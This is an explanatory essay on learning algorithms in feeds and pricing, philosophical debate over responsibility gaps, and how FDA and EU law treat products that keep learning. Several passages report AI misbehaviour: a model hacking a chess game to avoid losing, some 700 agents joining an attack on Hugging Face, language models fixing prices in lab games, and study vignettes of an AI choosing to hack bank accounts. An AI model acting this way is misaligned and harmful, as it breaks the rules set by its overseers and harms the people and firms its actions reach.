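One of the new rewards in Pinterest's recommendation system is for getting people to engage with pictures unlike anything in their history. This reward raised the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%. Someone who has only saved recipes might start saving pictures of gardens. Pinterest's records would look the same whether she had always liked gardens or had become interested in them because of the feed.

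The bedtime study has the same difficulty. Luo and colleagues' model assumes that each person's taste is constant, so it counts any rise in engagement after the campaign as the result of better matching. That may be right, but the viewing data alone can't confirm it.

Engagement can also change without any change in taste. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) showed 585 people versions of a Reddit feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would engage with it by about 40%. A 50% chance, for instance, would fall to 37.5%. People judged the post equally relevant, trustworthy and good wherever it appeared. So when a feed raises clicks on a topic, it may only have moved posts on that topic higher.

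The experiment on X provides firmer evidence of change because the researchers asked people for their opinions instead of inferring them from clicks. It shows that a ranked feed can change what people think about current issues within seven weeks, but not that the system selected posts because they would change people, as the simulated recommenders learned to do. X's system may have promoted posts that got a response, which shifted opinions as a by-product.

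To find out, researchers would need to check whether a feed keeps showing people posts that they seldom click at first, and whether it stops when its makers shorten the period over which they count rewards. Outsiders can't change that period on a commercial feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that users can limit a recommender's influence by clicking less whenever their opinions drift, but they have to notice the drift to do this.

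### How programs learn to keep prices high

Harm from pricing programs is easier to identify, because economists can calculate roughly what prices competition would produce. Suppose two shops each earn £400 a day if both charge a low price and £600 if both charge a high one. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns £900, while the other earns £100. On any single day, each shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so competition should bring both down to it.

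That changes if each shop responds to the other's price cut with three days of low prices. The shop that made the cut gains £300 on the first day and loses £200 on each of the next three, so it ends up £300 worse off. Neither shop then has a reason to cut its price, and customers keep paying the high price.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs took recent prices into account, so they could learn to respond to a rival's price cut. They consistently learned, from profits alone and without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. This still happened when the researchers varied the firms' costs, the demand, the number of competitors and the degree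 of uncertainty.

Programs can also arrive at high prices by learning too little. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which this happened to programs that did not explore enough, even though they kept too little information to punish competitors. In another case, two identical programs changed their prices in step, so neither learned what it could gain by undercutting the other. More experimentation might lower prices in such cases, but wouldn't necessarily do so if the programs had learned to punish.

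The owners in these simulations keep the control that matters to them. They wanted profit and got it, and they could set a maximum price at any time. Their customers bear the harm and can't change what the programs maximize.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the detailed price records that German law makes public to study what happened to profit margins. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them around the summer of 2017.

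Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted, since head offices often help pay for new technology. Using this method, two of the researchers estimated in an earlier article that the software raised margins by about 15% (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

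Margins didn't rise at petrol stations with no local competitor, though they should have if the pricing software had merely been better at judging what drivers would pay. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% (from 10 cents a litre to nearly 14, for example). This is good evidence that the software weakened competition.

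This is much weaker evidence that *learning* weakened competition. After every station in an area had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. A learned strategy of punishing price cuts would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed rule to match any cut at once. Fast responses alone could keep prices up, because a station that cuts its price gains a day of extra customers if its rival takes a day to respond, but almost none if the rival responds within minutes.

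Clark and Ershov say that the software's makers advertise machine learning, but outsiders could not see which program a station used. Some neighbouring stations may have had the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices by pooling their data. Similar suspicions about shared software have led to lawsuits in the United States over rents and hotel prices.

### A fixed seller facing a learner

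Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that replacing one of two learning algorithms with a fixed pricing rule can hurt customers, which suggests that learning is not the source of high prices.

Suppose two sellers offer the same item, which costs nothing to make. Buyers will pay up to £1 for it, and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Competition should push the price almost to zero. One seller uses a *no-regret* learner, which over time earns about as much as the best single price, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. The other picks a random price between £0 and £1 every day, regardless of what happens.

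If the learner charges *p*, it is the cheaper seller with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The learner settles on 50 pence, where these average earnings are highest. Buyers then pay 50 pence on half the days and an average of 25 pence on the others, or 37.5 pence overall. Neither seller threatens or punishes the other, and the random seller doesn't try to raise prices.

A better-chosen fixed rule raises prices further. The fixed seller can draw its prices at random so that, for any *p* between £0.37 and £1, the chance of its charging more than *p* is 0.37/*p*. The learner then earns an average of *p* × 0.37/*p*, or 37p, whatever it charges in that range, so if the fixed seller charges the highest prices slightly more often, the learner will move up to nearly £1. The fixed seller undercuts the learner about 63% of the time and also earns about 37p on average. Buyers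 pay 74p on average, matching the figure Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated for the best fixed strategy. Both sellers do well, so neither has much reason to change.

By contrast, if both sellers use learning algorithms of a common type, prices eventually become competitive. The proof's upper bound on how long this takes is more than 10⁶⁰ rounds with 20 possible prices, although real programs might take far less. The model is also simple, since it assumes that buyers never leave without buying and that each seller can see how the other chooses its prices.

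Even so, the result makes it very hard to judge a pricing program by itself. The same learner can produce low prices against one competitor and high prices against another. Although the fixed seller's prices are easy to predict, its effect on the market is hard to predict because it depends on what its competitor learns. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts, but the fixed seller would pass because it doesn't respond to anything.

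Some economists would not call this collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes uncompetitive pricing in general from the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices high. It cites a 2026 argument by the computer scientist Jason Hartline that some high prices are better explained by one firm's uncompetitive behaviour. Buyers pay the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because changing one firm's program may be enough when only that firm is behaving uncompetitively.

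Language models can also set prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which such models fixed prices in one market game and divided up the market in another. A model whose parameters no longer change can still respond to the prices it has seen, so it could keep prices high without further training. These experiments were laboratory games. The German petrol data can't show how language models would behave in a real market, because the pricing software came into use years before businesses had such models.

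### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted bedtime clip or none | The lasting effect of one small change to a feed | What the recommender learned and what users got used to |
| Ranked or chronological feed on X | The effect of ranking as X designed it | Learning, the company's objective, and posts from accounts people don't follow |
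| Old or new reward at Pinterest | The effect of the reward on a system that learns | Interests the feed found and interests it created |
| Petrol stations with or without pricing software | The effect on margins when all local rivals adopt | Learning, speed of response, and a possible shared supplier |
| Two learners, or one learner and a fixed seller | The effect of learning on prices | Very little, but only in a model market |

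A platform could separate learning from habit by repeating the bedtime campaign with four groups. Two would receive the clips and two would not, and in each pair the platform would freeze one group's user profiles, the records it uses to predict what each person likes. Suppose that after two months the clips had raised late-night use by 5% among people whose profiles kept updating and by 2% among those whose profiles were frozen. Learning about individual users would account for 3 of the 5 points, and the rest would come from the users themselves or from parts of the recommender that everyone shares.

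## Who is responsible for a strategy nobody chose

Suppose the platform ran that experiment and found that its recommender had learned to keep people up at night. Nobody there chose this, and the staff who promoted the bedtime clips wanted the opposite. They helped cause the late nights, but that doesn't mean they deserve blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, illustrates the difference with a scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly gets in her eye. She caused her colleagues' deaths, but people would blame her only if she had dropped the tube on purpose or carelessly.

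The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can do harm for which nobody deserves blame, because nobody had the control that blame requires. He called this a *responsibility gap*.

### The lift that stranded an executive

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias holds that someone is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control at first and passes it to the operator through the manual, which sets out what the machine will do in normal use. A candle needs no written manual because everyone knows how candles behave, so a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible. If the candle explodes, however, the maker is responsible, because no user plans for that.

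Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Her signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so she could not have saved it. People treat the loss as an accident and share the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

This arrangement doesn't work for a machine that learns in use. Its maker can't write a complete manual, because the machine's behavior will depend on what happens to it after the sale. So the operator never receives the control a manual normally gives, and the maker no longer has it either. Matthias says the programmer has transferred part of that control to the machine's surroundings, which may include a great many people. He concludes that nobody had enough control over some harms to deserve blame for them.

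His example is a lift system in an office tower that learns to shorten waiting times from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, causing a large financial loss. The maker may be able to prove that average waits will eventually become as short as possible, but could not have predicted or prevented this one. The maker also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error.

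Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the maker anyway. He also thinks people will not give up such machines, so he wants moral and legal ways to deal with the responsibility gap.

### What two footnotes do to the argument

In a footnote, Matthias allows that the maker might still be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual did not warn properly of the dangers. His argument still holds, since selling a lift is a different act from stranding an executive, but it covers far fewer cases. If the manual doesn't mention long waits, the maker can be held responsible for the omission. If it does, the building's owner bought the lift knowing that it would sometimes strand people, and by Matthias's own account of manuals the responsibility passes to her. The responsibility gap then contains only kinds of harm that neither of them knew about or could have discovered. A long wait is hardly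 such a harm, since it is one of the first things anyone would worry about in a lift.

Matthias adds that the maker may have had no safe alternative to sell. But the maker could have added a fixed rule that sends the nearest lift to any call left unanswered for five minutes. The lifts could keep learning within that limit, and the rule would prevent most half-hour waits without anyone having to predict what the lifts learned.

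In another footnote, Matthias accepts that makers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but he says this doesn't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors.

Suppose tests show that one call in 100,000 to a building's lifts leaves someone waiting for half an hour, and the lifts receive 5,000 calls a day. The maker can then foresee that this will happen about once every 20 days. If foresight of this kind is enough for responsibility, the maker and the owner can be held responsible for accepting that rate, even though they couldn't have predicted who would be left waiting or on which day.

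Rejecting statistical foresight altogether as a basis for responsibility would excuse too many people. A company that makes ordinary brakes also knows only how often they fail, not which cars they will fail in. If it could have made them safer cheaply, people would blame it for the crashes.

The statistics may go out of date, which is a better reason to distrust them than the one Matthias gives. New tenants with different working hours might cause the lifts to learn a policy that strands someone every day. New tenants would also affect lifts that follow a fixed rule, but the maker could work out how by running the same rule on the new traffic. With lifts that learn, someone has to keep measuring the waits. This is a loss of control, though a much smaller one than Matthias describes.

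The owner also gains some control. The lifts give her shorter waits on average than a fixed rule would, but less certainty about any particular wait. This is a small example of what van de Poel and Sand call a paradox of control in *Responsibility beyond Control*: people use technology to control more of the world, and in doing so create risks they can hardly control.

### People who take a known risk

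One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for things they couldn't control at the time. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she knew one might happen and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows it may kill civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car knows it may hit someone. Neither can predict when, but the kinds of accident are limited, and people have a duty to learn about them before using the machine.

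This also answers the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who made the best-known case for a responsibility gap in 2007. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon committing what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argued that the programmer and the commander would lack the control that blame requires, while the weapon could not suffer punishment. Since he believed a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, he concluded armies should not use these weapons. The handbook chapter compares the commander to an officer who gives a gun to a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, people will blame the officer, because he knew he was putting a weapon beyond his control.

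The reply works well when the harm is of a familiar kind, but a learning system may cause a new kind. The chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether anyone could have foreseen them depends on how specifically they are described. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, anyone might have predicted that AI agents would misbehave somehow, but hardly anyone would have predicted that about 700 of them would join an attack on another company.

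A sensible test of responsibility is whether people knew enough to take precautions. OpenAI could see a reason to isolate its agents properly without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier models had hacked a chess game to avoid losing, so it was reasonable to expect that agents set to practise hacking might try to get round the rules.

The chapter is less convincing when it calls the user the most obvious person to blame. The driver with epilepsy knows about her condition, whereas the owner of a self-driving car knows much less than its maker about how it fails. A company with the test results has usually taken the risk more knowingly than its customers.

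### Whether the gap is new, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) considers how people might hold a machine itself responsible, for instance by correcting its behaviour through sanctions. He admits that this is a more limited kind of responsibility than people have.

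People can correct machines, as Cursor did when it changed Composer's reward. But someone harmed by a machine often also wants an explanation, an apology or compensation. Retraining the lift may spare others a long wait, but it provides none of these to the executive who missed his meeting.

The philosopher Peter Königs accepted in 2022 that responsibility gaps may arise but argued that people needn't worry much about them. If somebody's negligence, recklessness or malice led a machine to do harm, he says, that person is clearly to blame, however independently the machine acted. A gap can therefore appear only when everyone took proper care. That was true in the Mars technician's case, which Matthias himself was content to treat as an accident.

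In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne replies that Königs contradicts himself. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition, because blame discourages people from doing harm. He also doubts that taking care can help. He says that even a company run by saints would have no control over what a truly autonomous robot did after its release.

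However, Champagne begins by saying that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. His real example is Matthias's lift, and its makers have some control over it because they choose what it learns to minimize and could cap waiting times. His point about deterrence is better, but he doesn't show how much deterrence would be lost. Makers who already have to pay for the damage have a reason to be careful whether or not anyone blames them.

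*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome and that autonomous machines let people embrace them. The argument has appeal when a hospital has one bed for two dying patients, and any doctor who chose between them would feel guilty for years. But it doesn't excuse the makers of the angry feed, who did not face a tragic choice.

### Explanation, oversight and care

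People want those who run a machine to do more than accept blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish at least four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The table applies them to a news feed.

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How a feed could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong one intended, foresaw or could control | Nobody foresaw that the feed would favour angry posts |
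| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | An engineer can't tell a user why she saw a post |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their actions to citizens | A health agency uses the feed for warnings and can't explain who received them |
| Active responsibility | Taking care to prevent harm and promote shared values | The team measures clicks and never asks about sleep |

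Matthias was concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations can also leave nobody to blame, even when none of their machines learn. A system can also be hard to explain without learning in use. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell her patient why a frozen model suggested a diagnosis.

One of Matthias's own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, doesn't depend on learning in use either. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, accepting that it would sometimes alarm healthy people. Those false alarms result from that choice, and they would happen even if the program never learned anything after release.

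Matthias could reply that dividing responsibility into four does not close the gap he described, because even a full explanation of the executive's wait might leave nobody to blame. But carelessness can contribute to this, since a team that never looks for harm can later say truthfully that it did not know. Whether people should accept this excuse depends on how easily the team could have found out.

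### Too little control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the problem with such machines is a gap in control and that responsibility gaps don't exist. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) restates the argument. By their definition, a responsibility gap arises when blame is fitting for something a machine does, but no human can be blamed. They think blame can't be both fitting and impossible, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible.

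They suggest two reasons why people believe in responsibility gaps. Some harms are accidents, and people wrongly assume that someone must be to blame. For other harms, somebody is indirectly to blame because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver can't steer properly, but he could have decided not to drive. With a machine, the earlier fault may lie with its designers, manufacturers or regulators.

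The charge of contradiction depends heavily on the definition. Matthias could say instead that a machine did serious harm, that people would normally expect somebody to deserve blame for such harm, and that nobody does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would answer that people expect this only because they imagine an adult in the machine's place, when a young child would be a fairer comparison. But when a young child does serious harm, people ask who was supposed to be looking after the child. That question leads back to indirect blame, where Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a much stronger case.

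They worry about *control gaps*. An agent has one if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. In practice, such an agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not, even if she injures someone just as badly, because people accept the risk that careful drivers pose. Those who build and regulate machines have a duty to close control gaps, for example through safety engineering, human supervision or rules that keep drones away from built-up areas.

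This approach is more useful than looking for a culprit, because people can apply it before anyone gets hurt. But somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A half-hour wait every 20 days may be tolerable in an office but not in a hospital where patients take the lifts to surgery. If the lifts are still learning, somebody also has to keep checking that they meet the standard.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones: *epistemic responsibility gaps*, which concern knowledge, and *control misalignments*.

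### Harms with many small causes

The lift harms a particular person at a particular moment, but the social effects of a news feed build up over months, and designers, users and advertisers may all contribute to them. In the example of the feed with calm and angry posts, the designers scored the feed on clicks. Advertisers gave the company a reason to want clicks because they pay for attention. Users clicked on angry posts more often than calm ones.

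Suppose the feed has shown 10 million angry posts, which drew 800,000 clicks, or 8%, while calm posts draw 5%. The feed would have promoted calm posts instead only if the angry ones had drawn fewer than 500,000 clicks, a drop of more than 300,000. If each user clicked on ten angry posts, more than 30,000 users would have had to not click, so removing any one user would not have changed which posts the feed promoted.

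In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that when many people contribute to a harm, the difficulty is that too many of them are responsible, rather than too few. The responsibility he means is *answerability*, a duty to explain oneself to the people harmed. On his account, someone is answerable if she helped cause a harm and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but people would be appalled if he said the death had nothing to do with him.

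Kiener holds that even a small contribution can make someone answerable. In one of his examples, a self-driving car speeds up when its software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions. The owner has recently fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both the engineer and the owner must answer for it.

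The German petrol stations resemble this example because margins in small local markets rose only where every station had adopted pricing software. If the software caused the rise, each owner's decision to adopt it was necessary, and even an owner who had never spoken to his rivals contributed to what local drivers paid. It is less clear whether he also had a duty to guard against high prices.

The feed is different because no single user's clicks were necessary or sufficient to make it favour angry posts. Kiener might still count such tiny contributions, but his other condition excludes most users, because someone who clicks on an angry post hardly has a duty to protect strangers from what the feed will learn. The company does have a duty to consider how its product affects people. Its choice of score also made a difference, since a large enough penalty for complaints would have given the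 same users a calm feed. The advertisers are in between. If one left, probably little would change, but several large ones acting together might persuade the company to reward something other than clicks.

So a harm can involve many people without leaving a gap in responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Several people were responsible, though it was hard to say how much blame each deserved. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, and a harmful feed is often closer to this than to a harm for which nobody is responsible.

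Responsibility can also change over time. Facebook kept giving extra weight to "angry" reactions after its own data scientists had linked them to misinformation. Even if nobody chose the effect at first, people who could have stopped it were by then choosing to let it continue.

Excusing companies for harm they haven't measured could give them a reason not to look for it, because careful companies would be easier to blame than careless ones. Pinterest, for example, discovered the harm to its less active users only because it kept measuring. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that someone who uses a machine to escape blame is indirectly to blame for what it does. The same reasoning should apply to a company that avoids finding out what its machine does.

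Some effects will still be too slow or uncertain for anyone to know about in time. If a feed made a country slightly more hostile over ten years, and the best research could not detect it until the ninth year, Matthias might be right that nobody deserved blame for the first eight years. The company could still have a duty to change the feed once it knew.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured whom people hold responsible for a harm. In five online experiments, participants from Britain and the United States read a story in which somebody hacks into bank accounts and steals money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result.

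In the first experiment, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for the user.

The next two experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who made which decision and then swapped the roles of human and AI. These were the average ratings:

| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
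|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When one party asked the other only for money, participants mostly blamed the one that chose hacking. When one party ordered the other to hack, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or obeyed it. They also blamed humans more for the same choice, rating a human who chose hacking 94 for blame and an AI 74. Letting the AI also choose its own goal made almost no difference.

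The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had found in tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the user had asked only for money and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants given the second version thought the developer had contributed to the loss about as much as the AI had. Compared with participants whose story mentioned no developer, they rated the user's contribution lower and the AI's about the same.

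In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his average ratings were 25 for cause and 28 for blame, compared with 51 and 50 for the same instruction when the story described a single AI.

This is a good reason not to use such ratings to decide who should be held responsible. Dividing the AI into two parts doesn't change what the user knew, what he asked for or what he could have prevented. If responsibility depended on the ratings, he could halve his own by describing the machine in more detail.

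Carro and Lagnado describe how people judge responsibility and don't claim that those judgments are correct. Given the debate about responsibility gaps, they find it notable that participants still held developers responsible when the AI had played a leading part. This doesn't refute Matthias, who thought it would be unjust to blame the makers but never denied that people would do it. Rating the AI as highly responsible also doesn't give the victims anyone who can compensate them, and it may distract from the company that built the AI, as critics of talk about machine agency fear.

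The stories were also much simpler than most cases philosophers argue about. Participants read exactly what each party had done, and the harm came from one obvious crime. None of the experiments compared an AI that had learned in use with one that had not, so they did not test the feature that Matthias thought made the difference. The experiments also can't show how people would judge a feed that made its users a little angrier over several months.

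Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about what caused a harm often rest on common sense, so these intuitions could still affect who has to pay.

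## How law treats products that keep learning

Under *strict liability*, a court can order the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes without deciding whether the maker was careless. Regulators can also keep a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. Lawmakers developed both methods for products that change little after they leave the factory, and have since had to adjust them for products that keep changing.

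### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. If a program that reads scans keeps learning after the review, the version the FDA approved may no longer be in use at any hospital.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a *locked* algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one answer in January and another in June. The FDA had already approved several devices that used machine learning, but their algorithms were typically locked.

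A locked algorithm can still be very hard to understand, since the FDA's examples range from simple look-up tables to complex classifiers. Frozen chatbots don't fit the definition of locked or adaptive well. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may give different answers to the same question, so it isn't locked, but it isn't adaptive either, because the difference doesn't come from anything it learned.

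The FDA described a spectrum from locked to continuously learning algorithms. It also divided adaptation into learning, when the algorithm computes a change, and updating, when the new version goes into use. This division helps with control because people can test a change before it goes into use. A program could learn from every patient in a hospital while the version in use stayed the same until its maker had checked the replacement.

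### Approving changes in advance

The FDA proposed letting makers submit a plan for future changes along with the original device. The plan would define a "region of potential changes" to the device and explain how the maker would keep each change safe. The FDA said it might need new legal powers for this, and Congress provided them in 2022. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a first final version in December 2024.

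In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained the scheme to manufacturers. A manufacturer can choose to submit a plan that lists the intended changes, describes how it will develop and test them, and assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It can then introduce any change that follows the plan without applying again.

One of the officials' examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its plan lets the maker retrain it to work faster, as long as its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. If retraining makes it 20% faster and no less accurate, the maker can release the new version. To change the dose of the imaging drug as well, the maker has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that.

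The FDA reviews the algorithm's limits and testing procedure. These stay the same while the algorithm changes, so the FDA doesn't need to predict what it will learn. Similarly, engineers can cap the gain of an adaptive controller without knowing what value the gain will settle at.

The limits have to be relative to a fixed baseline. Suppose a program finds 90% of cancers, and its plan allows each update to lose one percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates it might find only 80%, even though every update passed. If each version must instead come within one point of the original, the figure can't fall below 89%. The FDA asks makers to compare each changed version with the unchanged device, which guards against this gradual decline.

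Frequent updates make a fixed pass mark less reliable. Suppose a new version must find at least 88% of the cancers in a test set of 400 cancers. A version with a true detection rate of 87% will pass about 30% of the time by luck. If the maker's software tests another equally poor version on 400 fresh cases every week, the chance that at least one passes within ten weeks is about 97%. A test strict enough for yearly updates may therefore be too lax for weekly ones. FDA officials acknowledge that automatic updates add complexity and suggest that makers set clear boundaries on them.

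### What a plan leaves out

A plan covers only changes that someone anticipated, and those changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA's 2019 paper gives the example of a program that uses photographs to manage the healing of scars. Its manufacturer could not use the plan to make it start diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Even if the program learned to recognise melanoma quite well, a mistaken diagnosis would matter far more than a mistake about a scar.

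Approving changes to the device also does not address changes in its surroundings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine and so alters the images a model receives. A locked model could become less accurate while remaining exactly as the FDA approved it. In its 2019 proposal, the FDA also expected makers to monitor how their devices performed in real use, which would help in such cases. But monitoring the model's accuracy might not reveal that doctors had stopped looking carefully at the scans.

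A social media company could write a similar plan for a feed, for example by capping the share of angry posts. Choosing the measures would be harder. Doctors can often confirm a cancer with a biopsy, but nobody has an equally accepted test of whether a feed has been good for someone.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both fixed and adaptive systems. *Article 3* defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can qualify without learning after release. It must, however, infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

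Learning does matter for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. If such a system continues to learn, *Article 15* requires its developer to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a hiring program might learn from the performance of the people it recommended. If it starts out underrating graduates of one college, it recommends none of them and never receives the evidence that would correct it. Its developer could break this loop by having it recommend a few applicants it rates poorly.

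High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and pass it again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, the changes a learning system makes don't count as substantial if its provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's route, but the provider of a hiring program carries out the assessment without an outside body. The same company can therefore set the permitted range of change and judge whether it is safe.

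The rules also depend on what counts as the system. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". If a company retrained its hiring program by hand every month and kept it fixed in between, the program might not fit that description, although the same bias could build up. The Act would still apply, because Article 15 requires every high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people. But the company might need a new assessment for a change that a self-adjusting program could make without one.

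None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The amending law also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will relax duties for such products because other EU rules protect people equally well. News feeds are not on the high-risk list, and the EU regulates them mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

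### When a product becomes dangerous after its sale

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* sets out who pays when a defective product hurts someone. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has used it yet. Under the directive, software is a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When judging this, courts must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

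The directive's preamble is close to a reply to Matthias, who thought it unjust to blame makers for what their machines learned. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, a company that builds a product that can learn to behave unexpectedly "should remain liable" for any harm that behaviour causes. Matthias also thought that a maker could pass responsibility to the operator through the manual. Under the directive, however, listing every conceivable side effect doesn't make a defective product safe, and no contract can remove an injured person's right to compensation.

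Makers can normally avoid paying if they prove that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software still within their control, which can include machine-learning algorithms, according to the directive's preamble. A manufacturer has control if it authorises changes to the product or can supply updates. This definition doesn't mention prediction, so a maker that can still update a learning lift has control of it even if it can't foresee what the lift will do. Matthias believed that this lack of foresight meant the maker had lost control.

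A maker can use unforeseeability as a defence only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was within the maker's control; the maker's own knowledge is irrelevant. EU countries may remove this defence for certain products, or keep older laws that exclude it.

The maker's liability will depend largely on what courts consider the defect to be. If a heating system learns a dangerous way of saving fuel, its maker could argue that no expert would have foreseen that behaviour. An injured customer could reply that the defect was the lack of a temperature limit, which any engineer could have noticed. The preamble supports the customer's argument, but it is guidance and does not bind courts.

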